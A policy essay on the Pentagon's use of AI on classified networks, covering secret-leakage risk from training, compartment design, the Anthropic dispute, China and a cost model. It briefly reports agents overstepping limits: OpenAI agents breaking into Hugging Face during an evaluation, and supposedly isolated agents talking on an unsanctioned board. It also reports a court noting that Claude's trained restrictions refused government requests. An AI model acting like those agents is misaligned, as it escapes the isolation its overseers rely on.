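In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a different approach, in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which drew on a report by MIT Technology Review, a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data center with the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has begun.

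According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the models would be separate versions for military use, so the training should not put secrets into the models that companies sell to the public. The larger problem is controlling access within the government. Training adjusts a model's weights to better predict its training material, and afterwards no particular set of weights corresponds to a particular report. An administrator therefore cannot set access permissions for what the model learned from that report, as they could for the report itself.

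Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, told German that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. Raymond's company prepares data for retrieval systems and would presumably gain if agencies chose retrieval over training, but his warning follows from how training works. The plan's safeguards do not address it, because accredited buildings and clearances limit who sees the data during training, but not what later users can get out of the model.

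German went further and wrote that the right prompts could reveal the contents of any file used in training. That is probably too strong, since models retain some passages, especially those that appear many times, much better than others. However, officials could not be sure in advance which secrets a model had retained.

To keep the old protection, an agency would have to restrict the model to people with access to all its training data. If the 400,000 files came from 12 compartments, that might mean a few senior officials. If the agency instead gave the model to 500 analysts who each belonged to two or three compartments, it would be relying on the model to refuse questions about the compartments an analyst didn't belong to. The risk would grow if agencies moved the model between networks through the exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered.

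A model trained on years of intelligence reports would probably interpret their jargon better and find patterns that no search would. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice of how much data to provide a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She said a model with too little data cannot do its job.

A model trained on secret data answers quickly but is slow to update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, records that a Claude model does not change once it is in use, and that Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. If models trained on secret data work the same way, one trained in January would contain nothing from February's reports. An agency that had included a document by mistake would have to withdraw the model or train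 it again.

### A separate model for each compartment

An agency could limit the damage by training a separate model for each compartment and giving access only to people already admitted to that compartment. This makes the access decision simple. The model might still reveal information to members who have no need to know it, but any leak would stay within the compartment.

The drawback is that an agency with 12 compartments would need 12 models, and would have to train and test all of them again whenever it adopted a new release. If one team took two weeks to test each model, testing would take 24 weeks, compared with the 30 days Hegseth wanted for new models. Small compartments might not have enough data to improve a model at all. No model could connect the Iraqi militia with the Chinese drones unless the reports on both were in the same compartment.

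| Design | Who could obtain a document's contents | Speed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a permission check | People with permission to open it, if the labels are right | Slow to set up; new files available soon after they arrive | Misses connections to closed files |
| One model trained on everything | Potentially anyone who uses the model | Fast answers; new or withdrawn files require retraining | Best at broad patterns, but safe for very few users |
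| One model per compartment | Potentially anyone admitted to the compartment | Repeats training and testing for every compartment | Misses connections between compartments |

For most work, it seems best to train a model on unclassified military material, which would teach it much of the jargon, and to use retrieval to supply the classified information relevant to each question. Training on classified data makes more sense for narrow tasks with few users, such as recognizing a type of vehicle in classified satellite images.

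### The May 2026 agreements

The War Department announced in May that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* explained that IL6 is for information up to Secret and IL7 for highly restricted data. It was unclear at the time how the department would use the tools or when staff would get them.

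The department announced that the tools would "streamline data synthesis", or bring together information from many places. This is probably the most valuable thing an AI model can do for an intelligence analyst, but it also strains the need-to-know principle. The department did not explain which access design it would use, whether agents would have their own accounts or what the logs would record. Press releases don't usually include such details, and the department may have settled them privately. But an IL6 authorization alone cannot settle them, just as the IL5 authorization did not for GenAI.mil.

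The department also wanted to extend GenAI.mil to both classified levels. In April, German had noted that the platform could not retrieve documents from secure outside databases, unlike products from companies such as Palantir and Ask Sage. A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at every classification level, but would not discuss the timing or the software design. A classified version that only copied the unclassified one would be less risky than one connected to intelligence databases, but also less useful.

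### Agents in targeting

The military had already used commercial models in operations. MIT Technology Review, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, reported that models such as Claude were used in classified settings to analyze targets in Iran. Much of this work runs through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data. In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

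Combining several systems into one means that officers don't have to switch between screens and administrators maintain one set of permissions instead of ten. But a mistake in those permissions exposes more data, as the Army found when it put its battlefield data in a shared layer. An agent that plans strikes may need unusually broad access to data, including intelligence on the target, the positions of friendly troops and the number of missiles left. Few of the people who see its output need all three.

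*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Simple arithmetic supports them: if a proposed target rests on 30 reports and an officer spends two minutes on each, checking the proposal takes an hour. An officer with one minute can still approve or reject it, but has to trust the agent's summary of reports that may be wrong or out of date.

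Speed has military value because a mobile missile launcher may leave within the hour. The approval step could still be useful if the system showed the two or three most important reports and made any disagreement between them obvious.

### Agents in cyber defense

Agents that defend networks work with software and traffic more than with documents, and they can take actions such as disconnecting a computer. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build them. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the task force had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. The task force trains its agents in an isolated environment, then lets them work under human supervision on the Army's part of the defense network. It is unclear whether that includes classified systems.

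Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He described treating each agent like a new human operator, giving it limited duties, checking its work and gradually widening its role. The aim is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This is far more cautious than giving an agent its user's full permissions on the first day. But the comparison with people has limits, because a trusted operator's mistake usually affects a few machines before someone notices, while an agent could repeat the mistake across a network in minutes.

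A second Army project, Griffin, is meant to respond to attacks that move too fast for human analysts. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) lists Griffin's requirements. The agents must keep a complete record of every action. Administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it acts, stop pending actions within seconds and undo the commands it has given. By October the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies.

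These requirements closely match several of the eight safeguards and show that an urgent program can still require logs and human control. The undo function suits this job particularly well because an administrator can reconnect a computer that an agent wrongly cut off, but it would be much less useful for an agent that handles secrets.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried about "a bunch of agents roaming around" with weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. He called it a "reality check" that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An agency that gives each compartment its own agents would therefore have to test whether those agents are actually isolated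 from one another.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that the Army would be at a disadvantage if its adversaries used AI and it did not. His argument is stronger for cyber defense than for office work, because an automated attack can spread in the time a person takes to read an alert. It supports letting AI agents act quickly, but not letting them read more than their job requires.

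### Anthropic's limits and "any lawful use"

A supplier can also restrict what its model does. According to the district court's order, Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The national security version, Claude Gov, had weaker monitoring, which could not block anything and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the department was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

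As a safeguard, the policy amounted to a promise by the customer, which is weaker than a file permission. But it gave an officer a written reason to refuse an order to use Claude for a prohibited purpose, and it recorded the view of someone outside the chain of command about what the model could not do safely.

In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required similar wording in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) linked Hegseth's demand to his wish to adopt AI faster than adversaries like China, and reported that three other companies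 were negotiating their own terms.

The government mainly argues that command authority belongs with the president and the secretary of war because they answer to the public for military decisions and a supplier does not. If a company can forbid lawful uses, commanders may have to plan operations around its policies. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If he understood them correctly, that would be unworkable in an emergency. Joel Thayer made a broader version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

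Anthropic's argument is mainly about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

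The surveillance argument is essentially the problem of the 400,000 files. The law may allow an official to look up any one of a million records because no official could look up all of them. Once an AI agent can look up all of them, a use may remain lawful but have effects that Congress never considered.

Neither side's main argument fully rebuts the other's, because a commander's authority does not make a model more reliable, and a company's knowledge of its model's faults does not entitle it to decide how the country fights. Testing could have settled much of the dispute about reliability, since the department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before use. But the "any lawful use" rule removes the supplier's limits without requiring tests of the uses those limits had ruled out, and a use can be lawful even if a particular model cannot carry it out safely.

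### The designation and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to give way. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

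The designation rested on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. The California court considered the statute against sabotage and subversion by an "adversary" and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. A four-page memo from Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government later backed away from this claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The court also noted that, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

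The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one in a case involving a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The judges found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

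The majority also observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy, because restrictions trained into a model can make it refuse a request even if its maker has no access to it. At least one incident the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users.

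The department was free to buy from someone else, as the California court acknowledged, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Ending the contract would have fully protected command authority. The designation went further by barring the department's contractors from using Claude, and it probably affects how other suppliers negotiate. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

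On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed decisions that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

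### Moving to other suppliers

In early March the department told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier. No public source confirms that the department finished.

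Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. But he had an incentive to present the change as a success, and in May Federal News Network had reported that people across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools superior. He was more persuasive when he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever made it, because with several suppliers the department can keep working if one model falls behind, develops a fault or becomes unavailable.

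Having several suppliers also gives the department more to check. A model that replaces Claude in an existing system may handle hidden instructions or sensitive documents differently, so an assessment of the system with Claude is little guide to how it will behave with the new model. The department has not published how it retested its classified systems during the move. The department also has less reason to accept a supplier's limits, because a company that refuses a particular use now has seven competitors with agreements to work on the same networks.

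## Does competition with China justify looser security?

Presidents and defense leaders usually make the argument from competition in a sentence or two, as Hegseth did when he ranked the risk of moving slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. As a reason to loosen security controls, the argument needs five premises:

1. Military advantage depends on how quickly a country adopts AI.
2. China is adopting military AI faster than the United States, or with fewer checks, and so threatens to catch up or pull ahead.
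3. Security approval is what slows the United States down.
4. The delay costs more than the risk that looser controls would add.
5. Looser controls do not hand the gains to China through espionage.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If security approval is not the main cause of delay, for example, loosening it adds risk without saving much time. Some of the premises are still good reasons for other reforms even if the argument fails.

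### Does speed bring a military advantage?

There is some concrete evidence that competition with China justifies looser security. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). In the war with Iran, the military used Maven and Claude to suggest hundreds of targets with precise locations, which sped up the campaign. Hegseth told senators in late April that if the United States is better at this than its adversaries, "it's going to give us an advantage, and we have to maintain that".

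Speed matters most in cyber defense. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, said in September that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had grown tenfold. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) also quotes his warning that AI can chain together flaws that look insignificant on their own. A defender who waits a year for an AI tool could spend that time facing attacks that people are too slow to stop.

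Early adoption also gives a military time to practice. In their CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) pointed out that American companies can lead the world in AI while the American military falls behind in using it.

But the value of speed depends on what the military does with it. The official who described the Airborne Corps' orders gave no measure of their quality, and a bad plan that arrives early may be worse than no plan. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, support rapid adoption but warn that competition can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation, debate, and recalibration".

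The first premise is therefore plausible for long delays. A force that adopts a useful tool two years late loses two years of practice. It is much less clear that a force that gets a new model after 30 days has a meaningful advantage over one that gets it after 60, particularly if both still have to learn how to use it.

### How fast is China's military adopting AI?

The best public evidence that China is moving quickly is what its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has tried to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to suggest targets, find submarines, fuse data from many sensors and predict political unrest. Most of the requests they reviewed were small, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. This suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas cheaply and expected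 some to fail.

A request shows what a military wants, but the CSET study could not establish whether the projects produced working systems or how good those systems were. Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the most innovative companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from CSET, examined 2,857 contract awards from the same two years and found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led the market. Three to six months is also not obviously faster than the United States, where Anduril had a prototype of the Army's command network in a field test eight weeks after the award.

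*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated publications between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles included reports of units using AI to manage supplies and train troops. But on faster decisions in combat, which American officials worry about most, the researchers found only conceptual discussion and no evidence of actual use. The PLA may be keeping successes secret, and the findings may be out of date because AI develops quickly.

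More recent evidence suggests wider use. In November 2026, two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models. According to a secondhand summary, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the report describes the PLA using isolated internal networks to explore models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi for software development and AI agents. The report is evidence of adoption, but it does not support the claim that China adopts AI without checks, because isolating a network is a security control.

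Chinese military writers worry about many of the same technical risks as their American counterparts. Wang and colleagues found articles about hidden backdoors in AI systems, malicious code and made-up answers, as well as a method for rating how vulnerable different PLA systems are. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, called it a "severe threat" that models alter facts to suit a user's biases. Defense One (2025) described air force drills that mixed real targets with fake ones, and another PLA Daily article that warned commanders against becoming dependent on AI. None of this proves that the PLA enforces good security; the Pentagon has also written sensible rules that its programs did not follow.

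Some of China's obstacles are political. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, said Chinese officials fear that AI could use or produce information that contradicts Xi Jinping and Communist Party ideals. "They don't want to lose control over it," he said in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw a conflict between the PLA's centralized command and the decentralized decisions that effective use of AI requires. Such political control may slow adoption without making the systems safer.

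Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, identified unreliable data as a further problem. Xi has purged so many generals that only two of the seven seats on the commission that runs the military are still filled. Lim argues that frightened officers will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI systems trained on their reports will repeat the exaggerations. New military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows that false reporting happens. The problem would mostly affect tools that help commanders judge readiness or plan logistics, since a system that learns to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, for example, does not depend on officers' honesty.

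Lim also found that the number of PLA Daily articles insisting that human commanders have the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. These counts cover only what the PLA is willing to print, so they don't show how its units behave.

China may well be ahead in some areas. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones, and a Taiwanese academic told Military Times that the PLA now leads in AI for drone swarms. American officials also reportedly concluded that they were behind in autonomous drones. A lead in drones, though very important in a war over Taiwan, is weak evidence that the Pentagon should relax its rules on which files an office AI agent may open.

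Chinese AI models are also close behind American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That implies a lead of roughly five months, hardly different from six. The greater worry is that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

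The evidence supports the claim that China is adopting military AI broadly and, in places, quickly, but it does not establish that China is doing so faster than the United States. Yi said in April that Chinese academics frankly admit in their papers that the country cannot currently close the overall gap, and a March study from West Point called the American lead "commanding". The claim that China uses fewer checks has even less support, because there is no public figure for how long the PLA takes to approve an AI system for a classified network. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

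### The missile gap

American officials have overestimated a rival before, on a question just as hard to answer from outside. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a belief known as the missile gap.

In late 1959, American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they cut their figure to between 10 and 25. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a 1968 talking paper, acknowledged that the earlier estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and that nobody corrected them until 1961.

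The missile gap comparison was misleading. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it compared the number of missiles the United States had scheduled with an estimate of how many the Soviets might build. Contrary evidence was also slow to have an effect. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, estimated the ICBM program more accurately because they started from different assumptions.

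Claims about China's military AI rest on similar evidence. Procurement requests and speeches by generals indicate what the PLA hopes to have, much as Soviet factories and rocket tests indicated what the Soviets might build. Comparing China's plans with the Pentagon's current delays could produce the same kind of error.

The missile gap does not prove that today's warnings are wrong. Soviet rocketry had advanced, and American analysts had earlier underestimated the Soviets, expecting their first atomic bomb years later than it came. Chinese AI is also easier to check than Soviet missiles were in one respect, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, though how the PLA uses them is still mostly hidden.

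An overestimate also has different consequences in the two cases. An American president who believed in the gap in the 1960s might have bought missiles the country did not need, while a president who overestimates China's progress and loosens security in response makes American networks easier for China to enter.

### Is security approval the bottleneck?

Security approval causes some of the delay. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that Air Force authorizations routinely take three to six months, which makes the 30-day target for new models impossible to meet.

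But Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, also describes several causes of delay that would remain even if every authorization took a day. The military services label and store their data differently. A Navy model trained on sonar recordings is no use to the Army until someone retrains it on Army data, and the retraining fails if that data is in the wrong format or behind different access controls. The Air Force has a good guidebook on buying AI, but its program offices do not have to follow it. The Army develops much of its AI inside separate vehicle and aircraft programs, so different offices can build the same thing in incompatible ways.

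Testing adds another delay, separate from security approval. Suppose the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's evidence, because the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney recommends standard records for data and models, and levels of certification based on risk, which would save time without eliminating testing.

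Approval often runs alongside other work, so speeding it up may not get a system into use any sooner. Suppose a contract takes three months, and then a team spends seven months preparing data while security staff spend five months on approval. The system is ready after ten months, and cutting approval to one month would not change that, because preparing the data would still take seven.

The third premise fits some systems better than others. A chatbot that works only from documents its users upload needs little data preparation, so security testing can easily be its main delay, as may have happened with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. An agent that searches several classified databases needs a lot of data preparation, so security approval is less likely to be its main delay. The agent can also do more damage if someone skips that approval. Loosening controls will therefore tend to save the most time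 on the least dangerous systems.

Staffing matters too, because overloaded officials cannot review systems quickly whatever the rules are. A shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation for falling behind China. The West Point study counted more than 4,000 data centers in the United States and about 400 in China, although these totals don't measure how much computing power the Pentagon has on its classified networks.

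Stanton blamed old systems, saying the military had postponed maintaining its networks for three decades "to our potential peril" and that operators could no longer put off patches and upgrades. Outdated systems slow approval, because assessors find more problems, and make hasty approval more dangerous.

### A break-even test for looser controls

The fourth premise compares the cost of delay with the cost of added risk. In its simplest form, loosening a control pays only if:

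**months saved × value per month > added probability of a breach × loss from a breach**

The helicopter-parts agent can again serve as an example, with invented figures. Skipping an independent security test would put the agent into use four months sooner, and each month of use is worth $5 million, so the gain is $20 million. Skipping the test also raises the chance of a serious breach by 5 percentage points. A breach would cost $300 million, so the added expected loss is $15 million, which leaves a net gain of $5 million from skipping the test.

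The answer is sensitive to what the agent can access and what alternatives the Army has. If the agent can also read intelligence reports, a breach might cost $2 billion, raising the expected loss to $100 million. If the Army could save three of the four months by hiring more testers, skipping the test would gain only one more month, worth $5 million, for the same $15 million expected loss.

The calculation so far leaves out what China could gain from a breach. A breach that exposed the agent's workings and the records it uses could help China build its own version. If that shortened the American lead by 24 months, and each month of the lead is worth the same $5 million, the loss from a breach would grow by $120 million to $420 million. The expected loss would then be $21 million, which is more than the benefit of skipping the test.

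| Invented case | Gain from skipping the test | Expected loss | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts agent | 4 × $5 million = $20 million | 5% × $300 million = $15 million | Yes |
| The agent can also read intelligence | $20 million | 5% × $2 billion = $100 million | No |
| More testers would save three months anyway | 1 × $5 million = $5 million | $15 million | No |
| A breach also costs 24 months of lead | $20 million | 5% × $420 million = $21 million | No |

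If a breach would shorten the US lead over China, a more important race strengthens the case for looser security only when loosening is expected to save more time than it loses. This is because the race's importance raises the value of the months lost as well as the months saved. For example, if a shortcut raises the risk of a breach by 5 percentage points and a breach would erase 24 months of lead, the expected loss is 1.2 months. A shortcut that saves only one month would then lose more time than it gains on average, so it would not be worthwhile however valuable each month is.

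The calculation can also favor loosening. In a war, each month of use might be worth $50 million instead of $5 million. The four months would then be worth $200 million, while the expected loss, including the lead, would be $75 million. Commanders may therefore be reasonable to accept weaker controls in combat. Hegseth has instructed officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, which in effect means using the wartime figure in peacetime.

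Nobody outside the department knows the real figures, and the department may not know them either. The added probability of a breach is especially hard to estimate, and reforms that let teams install security patches sooner could even make a breach less likely. An official who wants to remove a control should at least estimate the time saved and what the control has caught in the past.

### What China could take

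China already gains a lot from American AI without entering a Pentagon network. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The White House accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

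Supporters of speed could use this as evidence for the fifth premise. The copying happens through commercial services, so stricter authorizations at the Pentagon would not stop it. Stolen models also go out of date, and if China is going to copy the models anyway, the United States may do better to use them quickly than to delay their use to protect them.

This is a fair point about models, but a breach of a defense network would expose operational data. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military researchers complain about a shortage of real-world data, for example on underwater conditions and complex air combat. Yi likewise said that the PLA lacks the operational data that American forces have gathered over decades of fighting abroad. China can imitate a commercial model by asking it questions, but it has no similar way to get the American targeting records, maintenance histories and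 sonar recordings that the department wants to connect to AI agents.

Stolen data can also stay useful for much longer than a stolen model. In one request in the CSET collection, the PLA sought AI to test encryption methods, apparently including one that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues inferred that the PLA might want to read old messages it had already collected.

An intruder might alter data instead of stealing it. Annett and Giordano list data corruption and model manipulation among the new ways to attack a military without firing a shot. If someone changed the repair records the helicopter agent uses, the Army might send parts to the wrong bases for months before anyone noticed.

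Agents can also cause a breach without a foreign spy, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five for systems that hold valuable military data. The evidence that China successfully copies American models also suggests that it could make good use of whatever else it obtained. The premise is much stronger for a tool that handles only public or routine information.

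### A model of racing

Many people worry that competition leads every side to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
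- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

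More rivals and more enmity between them reduce safety. Safety increases as differences in skill matter more to who wins the race, because cutting corners then helps less.

The surprising result is about information. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that the largest possible difference in skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

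| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to have a chance, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. They found that when enmity between teams is low, it can also be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

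The missile gap suggests one way to apply this to China. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.8, the safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the leader wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it lowers safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress is therefore dangerous even if the rival does nothing, and more dangerous the more firmly officials believe it.

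The model leaves out several factors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could let teams be uncertain about each other's abilities or dislike some rivals more than others. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that teams may need some safety just to build a system that works. The objection applies strongly to military AI, since commanders will stop using an agent that gives them false answers. Military competition also has no single finish line, so a country that is a month late can usually still catch up.

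For the Pentagon, the model's most important omission is theft. In the model, cutting precautions helps only the team that does it, but weaker security could also let rivals copy part of the work. If each cut raised every rival's score by half as much as the team's own, and nobody knew anyone's capability, a cut would improve the team's position by only half as much as in the original model, and the team would choose twice the level of safety. With five teams and the figures in the table, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent. If rivals could copy the whole gain, cutting precautions would bring no advantage.

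This change depends on the teams knowing about the copying and taking it into account. A country that counts the months it saves but ignores what its rivals can steal will still choose the lower level of safety.

### Faster checks or fewer checks?

The value of early adoption is a good reason to make checks faster. The evidence that authorizations take months is another, because much of that time goes to repeated work and waiting. Removing those delays adds almost no risk, so even a small time saving passes the break-even test. Courtney's common testing standards would also save time at almost no added risk, by letting the Navy start from the Air Force's evidence.

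China's progress adds urgency but is little help in deciding which controls to remove. If the PLA runs its experimental agents on isolated networks, giving US agents wider access would not match what China is doing. The evidence on China is more useful for deciding what to fund first, such as drones and cyber defense.

To justify removing a particular security check, officials would have to show that it does more harm than it prevents. They could probably show this for some tools that handle routine, unclassified information, where a breach would do little harm and China would gain little. They might also show it in a real emergency, provided they set a date to restore the check and kept to it. This would be much harder to show for agents that can search classified databases, because the possible loss is larger, China lacks that data, and security approval is less likely to be the main cause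 of delay.

Stanton has as much reason as anyone to want AI quickly, because he has to defend the Pentagon's networks against automated attacks. He says the military must automate its cyber work, but he refuses to accept an agent that its operators do not understand. He said an unexpected change to a network could cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire, which he called "an unacceptable risk." He suggested testing agents first on digital twins, which are detailed copies of a real network. A team could run many such tests in the time it now takes to get one approval.
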